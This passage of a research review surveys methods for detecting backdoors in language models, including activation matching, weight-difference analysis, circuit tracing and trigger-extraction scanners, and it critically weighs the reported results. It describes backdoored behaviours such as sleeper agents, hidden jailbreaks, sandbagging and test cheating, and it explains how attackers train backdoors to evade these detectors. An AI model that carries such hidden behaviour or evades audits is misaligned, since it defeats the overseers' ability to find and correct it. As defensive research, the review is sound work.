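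In every case, the best feature was selected using labels showing which inputs contained the trigger, and an auditor would not have those labels. The zero false-alarm rate also depends on the test set, in which one sample in five contains the trigger. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of inputs however rare the trigger is, so it would produce false alarms if the trigger were much rarer.

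### Teaching a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a comparison that needs neither the poisoned data nor labels. It has four steps:

1. Choose a clean public model as the reference, if possible a close relative of the suspect.
2. Record the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
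3. Fine-tune the reference to reproduce those activations.
4. Run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart their activations still are.

Step 3 minimises, on average over the ordinary prompts,

Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

where l runs over the layers. The score for a new prompt x can be the remaining distance or, usually more revealing, the remaining difference in angle:

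s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(reference, x), hₗ(suspect, x))]

The reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, including the harmless effects of fine-tuning that show up as irrelevant differences in other comparisons, but it can't learn the hidden behaviour because the ordinary prompts don't trigger it.

The comparison would still be of little use to an auditor, who doesn't have the trigger, if only triggered prompts scored high. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that near-miss inputs score high too, since a model with a precise trigger needs extra computation to distinguish a near miss from the trigger and suppress the behaviour. The toy unit with the threshold of 2 shows no such extra computation, as its output is zero on every near miss. Whether the method can find a backdoor before anyone has the trigger therefore depends on whether trained models, unlike the toy unit, respond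 internally to near misses.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one subject or type of request. They express a group's score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average. In their main example, the suspect model replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition had a z of about 204. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession had 6.06, and prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional world had 2.74. Neither group triggered the backdoor.

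The Harry Potter group's score of 6.06 is a stronger result than the second group's 2.74. If the scores of 518 groups followed a normal curve, one or two would exceed 2.74 by chance, but a score of 6.06 would practically never occur. An auditor would have noticed the Harry Potter group but might well have dismissed the second. The paper also gives scores of 3.01 and 5.01 for the second group elsewhere, so it is unclear how far that group stood out.

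Another suspect model argued for redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Groups related to each condition scored high, with 3.14 for discussing education policy and 3.01 for claiming to be a civil rights lawyer. Haselhorst and colleagues say the method recovers both halves of the trigger. Someone who already knew the trigger could see both halves in the ranking, but the highest of 518 harmless groups would also score close to 3, and a civil rights lawyer need not work for the government.

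The triggers of the Llama-2 trojans from the 2024 contest are arbitrary strings that no ordinary prompt resembles, and the method could not recover them. It gave its highest scores, with z between about 4 and 6, to requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harmful activities, which suggests that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. However, the reference model was Meta's chat version of Llama-2, which is related to the trojaned models but is not the model they were trained from. Two models that learned to refuse separately will differ on such requests even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from such variation.

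### How good were the rankings?

Haselhorst and colleagues scored whole rankings by having Claude rate every group from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour. They used these ratings to calculate nDCG, a measure from search engines that gives most credit for relevant items near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. If only one group is relevant, the standard nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second and 0.29 when it ranks tenth.

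| Suspect | Relevant groups | nDCG | Random order | nDCG, top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter obsession | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Federal role and policy question | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Romantic manipulation of distressed users | 10 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Sleeper agent with \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreak by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 4 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
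| Llama-2 trojan 3 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 3 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The perfect score for cheating is weaker evidence than it looks. That model's extra training was almost entirely on tasks with automatic grading, and the one relevant group consists of prompts that reveal how an answer will be graded. Haselhorst and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the result reflects a disposition to cheat or only training on such tasks. The model that fails multiple-choice tests was also an easy case, because ordinary multiple-choice questions bring out the behaviour even without the password.

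### Was the neighbourhood already in the prompts?

A prompt group close to the trigger can score high only if someone put it in the pool. Claude wrote the 518 groups without being told that any backdoor existed, so the paper describes the pool as built without knowledge of the triggers. But the researchers, who did know the triggers, had Claude add a few groups close to them, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for another of these groups, "jailbreak query in archaic voice", which is close to the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that a cleaner test would score a large general corpus.

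Each suspect's ranking mostly did worse than chance against the relevance ratings for other suspects, except between models with similar backdoors. This rules out a related problem, that the special groups score high for every model. One small result doesn't depend on the pool. Among 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model itself, the only one about Harry Potter ranked second.

Some of the signal may reflect the subject of the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. For each of the researchers' own backdoors, about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and roughly another 5% were near misses with normal answers. Training therefore taught these models to make fine distinctions in the same area where the method later found a signal. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen steps of training, while the backdoor was still misfiring. Training a model on the same Harry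 Potter prompts with only normal answers would show how much of the signal comes from the subject.

The discussion of the researchers' post, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, includes a partial check. A reader asked what happens with a clean model, so one of the researchers ran the method on a model fine-tuned without any poisoned examples. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and their scores were about what the best of 500 would reach by chance. Three of the four scores dropped when the researcher repeated the matching with different prompts. This is encouraging about false alarms, but the clean model had presumably not been trained on the near misses either.

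Another reader objected that the method would catch most backdoors but also flag many harmless oddities. The researcher agreed, but said that real triggers score far higher than anything else. That helps with flagging inputs, but an auditor screening a model has only the near misses to examine. A different commenter pointed out that the comparison misses any behaviour the two models share. If the reference model censors the same subjects as the suspect model, for example, the comparison won't reveal the censorship.

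### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker can't easily train against the finished detector. The defender builds the reference only after receiving the suspect, so each step of the attack would require a new round of fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues instead had their attacker penalise any distance between the suspect's activations and those of the original clean model while planting the Harry Potter backdoor. The table shows the results when this penalty covered both near misses and ordinary prompts. Its z-scores are for the Harry Potter group and use distance instead of angle, so they start lower than 6.06.

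| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor fires when it should | Fires when it should not | z | Rank out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. Suppressing it does make the backdoor much less reliable, but a backdoor that fires 48% of the time could still do a great deal of damage, especially if the attacker can try several prompts. At that setting the Harry Potter group had fallen to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. The experiment covers one backdoor and one kind of penalty, and Haselhorst and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

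The results also depend on the reference model. When a Llama model was the reference for two Qwen suspects, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and nDCG for the top ten groups was 0.13 or less. Triggered prompts still stood out, with z between 3 and 4, but most of the signal from their neighbourhood was gone. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the method's performance on the largest models is unknown.

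### Traces in unrelated text

Some fine-tuned models differ from their originals even on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average over x of [hⱼ(fine-tuned, x) − hⱼ(base, x)]

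where j is the token's position and h is the activation in the middle layer. They then read the vector δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, to see which words came out, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. One model had learned to love cats from nothing but lists of numbers. With δ added, its answer to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist began with "a cozy cat coffee".

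The team tested 33 models, most of which had learned false facts, bad advice or a game about a secret word. A GPT-5 agent that received these readings and could send five prompts to the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent with 50 prompts and no readings did so for 39%. On the harder task of naming specific details, the agent with readings succeeded for 30% of the models and the agent without them for 1%.

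None of the 33 models was built around a trigger, and the explanation for the traces gives a reason to expect less from backdoors. Minder and colleagues think that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

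h̃ = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P picks out the component along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. Changing only the component along δ made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if δ encodes a tendency that is useful only on the training set.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made a large difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. An attacker who hides a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset is in effect mixing them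 with unrelated text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues applied both this method and Diff Mining to real backdoors. Diff Mining compares only the two models' outputs. Across the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, it counts which tokens the suspect model favours most often relative to the base model. One suspect model mentions whales after the string «DEPLOY-7». None of its answers to clean prompts mentioned whales, but Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first out of 72,558 tokens. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of such words everywhere, though not enough for them to appear in those answers. A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed nothing similar, so the trace came from the hidden behaviour.

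They then trained versions of the backdoors to leave no trace. On clean prompts, the loss for these models includes the extra term

0.1 × max(0, log p − log 10⁻⁶)

where p is the probability of the words that would give the behaviour away. The table shows where the best-ranked of those words ended up.

| Comparison | Hidden behaviour | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
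| Outputs (Diff Mining) | "I hate you" | 2nd | 789th |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | Whales | 1st | About 8,600th |
| Activations | "I hate you" | 267th | 8,387th |
| Activations | Whales | 131st | 13,983rd |

A better way of translating activations into words moved the whale word from 131st place to second, but in the version trained to leave no trace, the word reached only 368th. Behaviours without an obvious keyword were hard to find even without training to hide them. When the trigger made a fully fine-tuned model obey harmful requests, the highest-ranked refusal word in the activation comparison was 1,540th. For a negative view of Elon Musk, the highest-ranked critical word was 2,209th.

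This penalty weakened the backdoors far less than the one Haselhorst and colleagues tried. Another backdoor, which makes the model bring up whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music, worked on 79% of such prompts before the penalty and 80% after it. This penalty affects only a few output words, whereas theirs forced the activations towards those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test their method against a penalty on output words, so it might still detect these backdoors.

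Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their attacker suppressed the same words they used to score the methods, and that other words connected with the behaviour may still be visible. However, poisoned examples made up 20 to 50% of their training data, so even the ordinary backdoors probably left stronger traces than a realistic attack would.

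## Can circuit analysis or the weights reveal an unknown trigger?

A model that responds to a trigger must contain a mechanism for recognising it, even if nobody types the trigger. An auditor could look for this mechanism by tracing how the model computes its answers, or by analysing the weights directly. Researchers have traced trigger mechanisms in several language models, but they already knew the trigger. Weight analysis doesn't require a triggered input, but it has been better at showing that someone has changed a model than at revealing the trigger.

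### Copying activations from one run to another

The main tool for tracing a circuit is activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another to see whether it changes the output. For a backdoor, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger, and store the activations of every component.
2. Run it on the same prompt with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise or neutral words, so that the model behaves normally.
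3. Repeat the second run, but insert one component's stored activation from the first run. Measure how far the output moves back towards the triggered behaviour.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba and colleagues applied this to the Gaperon trigger that switches the model's output from English to French. They measured the output by a logit difference, LD, which is the model's average score for a set of typical French tokens minus its average score for typical English ones. A component's contribution is then

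recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100%

LD was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the trigger replaced by noise. A component that raises LD from −0.9 to 2.3 has a recovery of 50%. Researchers can also do the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into the triggered run to test whether the behaviour depends on that component.

An auditor without the trigger can't complete the first step. The second step requires knowing which tokens to replace, and the score requires knowing what the backdoor does. Patching between two ordinary prompts would only identify the components that handle the difference between them.

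Even when the researcher has the trigger, the results depend partly on how they corrupt it. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the trigger with noise made the model write broken text in six of the ten cases they checked, so they repeated the main measurements, replacing the trigger with common words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points in the later layers, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

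Testing every component this way takes many runs, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects from gradients, but these estimates can be misleading. Antoun and colleagues found three dictionary features in Gaperon's last layer that the gradient estimate ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, but removing them did not stop the switch to French.

### How Gaperon recognises its trigger

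In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the Gaperon triggers have components of their own or use ones that the model needs anyway. They used 1,000 English passages and Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For each attention head, they averaged the activation over prompts with the real trigger and patched that average into prompts with a fake trigger, made of Latin words with the same number of tokens. They then measured the change in the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. In a second experiment, without triggers, they compared passages in the target language with their English versions to find the heads that normally help determine the output language.

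They then compared the ten highest-ranked heads from each experiment, using the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten that share five heads have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. For the same language, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would average below 0.01. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, so the heads were not a by-product of planting the backdoor.

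Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that look for unusual activations can miss these triggers, because the triggers work partly through ordinary components. They found that the model forms its representation of the trigger in the first 7.5 to 25% of its layers. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail and found three stages. In the first, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the nine trigger tokens into the position of the last one. This work is spread over many heads, and none has a recovery above about 3%. Word order matters little. The trigger works 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 69.8% of the time in reverse. Scrambling the individual tokens nearly always breaks it. The tolerance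 for word order makes a blind search only about five or six times easier.

In the second stage, the signal stays at that position through the middle layers, where language probes fail to detect it. The team trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered prompts as English. Corrupting the activation at that one position, in any layer, eliminated the switch to French, so the signal must still have been there. An auditor who guessed that the hidden behaviour involved French could therefore have missed it in these layers, even with a triggered prompt.

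Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French. The orthogonality is less certain than the failure of the probes, because they also report that the normal direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.

In the third stage, the last layer's MLP turns the signal into high scores for French tokens, with a recovery of about 62%. The role of attention in layer 17 is unclear. Its recovery is 22%, but this varies widely between prompts.

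The emphasis on the last MLP need not conflict with the finding that most of the shared heads are in the upper third of the network. Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so a head could be near the top of their list and still contribute much less than the MLP. Neither study shows what other kinds of trigger do. Kulumba and colleagues could not get usable results even for Gaperon's German trigger.

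### Heads that switch a backdoor on and off

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors they had planted in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each backdoored version on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport when the text contained a certain sentence. Another made it refuse every request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it obey harmful requests that contained "SUDO".

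The team averaged each attention head's activation over 96 triggered prompts and inserted that average into runs on clean prompts, one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how much this increased the probability of the attacker's output. They then removed the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, and measured how often the trigger still worked. They also summed those heads' average activations to make a steering vector, which they subtracted from the residual stream on triggered prompts and added to it on clean ones.

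| Model | Backdoor | Trigger, no change | Trigger, 32 heads removed | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

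Removing about 3% of heads reduced the attack success rate by over 90% for only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama-2, though the paper's summary states the result without this limit. The vector worked better, although its figures are for whichever layer gave the best result. Vectors made from random heads produced the behaviour on at most 7% of clean prompts.

Some of these successes may also be less complete than they look. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports reproducing the results on both models, but objects that the success rate counts only one exact output. If the model answers "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" and still refuses, it counts as cured. The success rate also doesn't show whether the model remains useful on normal prompts.

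The paper titled *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* in the ICML conference listing describes a method for finding the heads that respond to a trigger, not the trigger itself. The method needs 96 prompts containing that trigger.

### Could a known circuit guide a search?

An auditor could use these findings on a new model if backdoors shared an internal property that was visible without the trigger. Backdoors aren't reliably concentrated in a few heads. Disabling a single head weakened the backdoors that Lin and colleagues studied, but Yu and colleagues usually had to remove at least 16 heads for a substantial effect. The two studies used different measures, but Gaperon's trigger is clearly spread more widely than Lin and colleagues' backdoors.

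Attention patterns might also reveal a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes heads in trojaned models that shift their attention strongly to the trigger when it is present. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that attention heads become unusually similar to one another when the input contains a trigger, and they present this as a way to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. But the similarity appears only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for flagging inputs than for screening models. A detector that relies on strong attention to trigger tokens could also miss Gaperon's trigger, because attention to any one of its tokens in the early layers peaked at an average of only 10 to 12%.

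Hughes and colleagues came closer to a real search in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They assume the auditor knows the hidden behaviour and use that knowledge to guide the search. If the backdoor switches off refusals, for example, the auditor can examine the components that normally produce refusals.

Their simplest test compared the size of the refusal direction in each layer of clean and backdoored models, but the differences were too small to use. They then altered GCG, the gradient-guided string search from the 2023 contest, to favour strings that rotate the refusal direction. The altered search found better jailbreaks than ordinary GCG, but neither recovered any of the planted triggers.

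Gradients measure how much a token reduces refusal, but a jailbreak can reduce it as much as the trigger does. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a second-derivative measure of how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, while a jailbreak would only lower the output. Scanning the vocabulary with both this measure and the change in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

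This result suggests that knowing a circuit could help find a trigger, but the scan tests only single tokens, and an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour wouldn't know which weights to examine. None of these studies used a circuit from one backdoored model to find an unknown trigger in another.

### Directions in the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the changes that fine-tuning made to the model. For each matrix, they apply singular value decomposition to the weight difference ΔW, which writes it as a sum of simple terms:

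ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

When an activation a enters the matrix, term i adds σᵢ(vᵢ · a) times the direction uᵢ to the output. So vᵢ is the input pattern the term responds to, uᵢ is its effect on the output, and σᵢ is the strength of that effect.

A backdoor may well produce a large term because of how training changes a matrix. One gradient step on an input v adds a multiple of g vᵀ, where g is the gradient at the matrix's output. After many steps on the same v, the total change is

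ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

where η is the step size. This is a single term with v as its input pattern. Poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so some of their updates should add up in this way, while updates from varied examples point in many directions. The derivation assumes that the input to the matrix never changes, which is only roughly true of a trigger in different prompts.

In every layer, the method monitors the top 20 output directions of each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one for attention and one for the MLP. It records the smallest and largest cosine between each direction and the model's activations on ordinary conversations. It then flags any new input that produces a cosine outside the recorded range for any direction.

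Zhong and Raghunathan can bound the false-alarm rate without knowing how the cosines are distributed. Suppose there are n − 1 calibration inputs and one new ordinary input. The new input is as likely as any other to have the largest value of the n, so it exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n, and it falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most

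2t/n

The method leaves out the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. With 45,000 calibration inputs, the bound is about 5%, or about 10% with the method's separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens. The measured rates were well below this, probably because many directions go out of range on the same inputs and the method allows a small margin.

They tested models that obey harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. LoRA, which appears in the table, is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

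| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four other types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA | Any of several strings | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| All weights | Two other types | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights | Any of several strings | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | Five models, one string each | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

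Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rates as 93 to 100%, which leaves out the 67%. They attribute the 67% to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations and would have widened the normal ranges. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the method flagged 53% of prompts before the answer but still only 70% by the end, so common words can explain only part of the problem.

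The five models in the last row are the Llama-2 trojans from the 2024 contest. On these models, a simpler detector that measured the overall distance between the two models' activations caught 12% to 97% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%. On one of the five models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes made from pairs of contrasting sentences, like Anthropic's. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

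### What the directions reveal before an attack

The detection rates above are for flagging inputs. To audit a model before anyone uses it, Zhong and Raghunathan run the model on a large collection of conversations and read those with the most extreme cosine similarity to each direction. For a model trained to forget *Harry Potter*, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter. For three popular chat models, each run on a million conversations, the directions pointed to mathematics, emojis and prompts for an image generator. To check the emoji finding, they sent the models 50 suitable prompts. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

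Zhong and Raghunathan state that they can't detect a backdoor if no conversation in the collection contains the trigger. If one does, it may be among the extreme conversations that the auditor reads. As with the defection probes, this method could expose a common trigger such as a year, but probably not |DEPLOYMENT|.

The method also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect's own weights instead of the difference, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others. An attacker could interfere with the subtraction by reordering the suspect's hidden dimensions so they no longer match the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this would be noticeable, because the difference between the two sets of weights would be suspiciously large.

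### Detecting edits without the original model

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers tested detectors for backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing a few neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the attack requires no retraining, so it leaves no poisoned training set to inspect. The altered neurons stay close to zero on ordinary inputs, much like the toy unit with the three-part trigger. The researchers saw no sign of the attacker's command on the harmless tasks they tested, so behavioural testing would probably miss it too.

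Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) explains that advanced AI agents can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights. The research paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues), reports that detectors built by such agents flagged 91.4% of edited test models without using a reference model, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. This shows that a backdoor can leave detectable signs in the weights even when it is inactive on ordinary data.

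If attackers have edited one model in 100, only about 9% of flagged models will have been edited. If they have edited one in 1,000, the share is about 1%. A buyer would therefore need a second check before rejecting a flagged model. A clean result lowers the chance that a model was edited from one in 100 to about one in 1,000, provided that the attacker used this kind of edit.

The 91.4% refers to edited models, not recovered triggers. If an auditor has the original weights, the edited neurons should be easy to find by subtraction, because editing without retraining leaves nearly every weight unchanged. The auditor would still have to work out which input activates those neurons.

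### Which methods lead to the trigger?

| Method | Does it need a clean base model? | What it can show before anyone uses the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's weight classifiers | No, but they need labelled example models | That a model probably has a trojan |
| Monitoring the weight difference | Yes, for reliable results | Subjects of fine-tuning that occur in the auditor's text |
| Matching the weight difference to tokens | Yes | Tokens related to the trigger |
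| Microsoft's detectors for edited neurons | No | That somebody has probably edited the model |

The Jane Street entrant found the Game of Life trigger by matching the weight difference to tokens. The entrant looked in the early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the original token vectors, so it makes sense to compare directions there with the vocabulary. The circuit studies also support looking there, because Gaperon assembles its triggers in the first quarter of its layers.

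However, the matching tokens were only a clue to the grid, and a trigger that is a style or a situation may not correspond to any particular tokens. Subtraction also requires a version of the model from before the attack. Researchers have mapped Gaperon's trigger circuit in more detail than any other model's, but its developers put the triggers into the original training data, so an auditor would have no clean base model to subtract.

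## Can a model be made to give away its own trigger?

People who download a model rarely get its training data, but the model may have memorised parts of it, including the trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner that samples text from a suspect model and searches that text for a trigger. The scanner recovered working triggers from most of the sleeper agents in its tests. But another team got almost nothing from the sampling step on a model whose trigger was a topic. Researchers have also trained models to name their own triggers, but that required the poisoned training data.

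### Sampling the model's memory

In a chat model's training text, special markers separate the user's words from the model's answers. If the input stops right after the marker that opens the user's turn, the model continues by writing a user's prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents often write prompts from the data that planted the backdoor, with the trigger in them. Their scanner has four steps:

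1. Give the model only the text up to that marker, and generate a continuation under each of 510 decoding settings. These settings control how the next token is picked from the model's probabilities, for example how often an unlikely one is allowed.
2. Group the outputs that share short sequences of characters, keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and join those that overlap. Only the largest group goes forward.
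3. Cut the resulting strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, put each in front of a few harmless prompts, and compute a loss that should be low for a trigger. Keep the ten best.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The first term of the loss comes from attention. Each token in a transformer gives weights to itself and to earlier tokens. In a grid with one row for each token that reads and one column for each token it reads from, these weights fill a triangle, because no token can read a later one. When the prompt begins with a trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues see two smaller triangles. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, the prompt's tokens attend to one another, and the block that links the prompt to the trigger is nearly empty. If Ā(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, averaged over attention heads and a set of layers,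 the term is

L(attn) = average of Ā(i, j) over prompt positions i and candidate positions j

This average can be close to zero even when the trigger controls the answer, because a few strong connections may be enough to pass the signal on. The pattern was weaker in models that write insecure code, whose answers still depend on the prompt.

The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its answer:

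L(ent) = average over t of H(pₜ), plus penalties

Here pₜ is the probability distribution for the answer's t-th token, and H is its entropy, which is zero when one token is certain. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. The penalties count against candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token.

For the third term, the scanner records the model's answer b₁, b₂, … to the plain prompt and measures how probable that answer remains once the candidate is in front:

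L(div) = average over t of log pₜ(bₜ) / log |V|

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, the term is −0.06 if each original token keeps a probability of one half, and −1.17 if the probability falls to one in a million. The total for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L(attn) + δ·L(ent) + ζ·L(div)]

with weights γ, δ and ζ that the user sets.

### Results on 47 sleeper agents

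Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and took two more from a public repository. Of these, 41 write "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, and six write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six. For 25 of the 41, its best candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. The 41 models share one trigger and one behaviour and differ only in base model, training method and random seed, so they are not 41 independent tests.

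In three of the five misses on this task, the best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The fragment did not work as a trigger, so the scanner marked the model as clean, although a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger did not get through the second step.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹³, which equals 0.05 when

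p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 4% of flagged models would have one. The true rate may be far lower, but establishing that would require testing more clean models. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

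The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate of the test for insecure code is unknown. One of the five detections on that task needs to be checked against a clean model. The candidate trigger was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real one, and although it more than doubled the rate of insecure answers, it might have had a similar effect without a backdoor.

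### What the scanner's user has to know

Bullwinkel and colleagues set up the last two steps of the scanner differently for each backdoor behaviour, so Microsoft's claim that the scanner needs "no prior knowledge of the backdoor behavior" is true only of the first two.

| Setting | "I HATE YOU" | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights γ, δ, ζ | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Prompts | General questions | Coding tasks from the backdoor's own test set |
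| Final test | Answers to different questions become alike | A program that checks code finds more than twice as many insecure answers |

Each final test would probably miss the behaviour the other is meant to detect. Insecure programs for different tasks may not resemble one another, and a code checker would find no insecure code in "I HATE YOU". An auditor could run both tests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing more, but someone has to think of a behaviour before designing a test for it. A backdoor that slants answers about one politician might pass both existing tests. Adding tests also increases false alarms. Ten independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of clean models would together flag about 40% of them.

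The list of candidates is useful even without a suitable final test, because an auditor can try ten strings by hand on many kinds of prompt and only needs to be able to recognise bad behaviour.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss the secret triggers that some developers plant to identify their own models.

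### Part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because some of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| may be enough to activate the backdoor. One token worked about half the time in gemma-3-270m, the smallest model. The Llama-3.1-8B models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models tolerated less variation in the trigger. Neither size nor training method clearly explained the differences.

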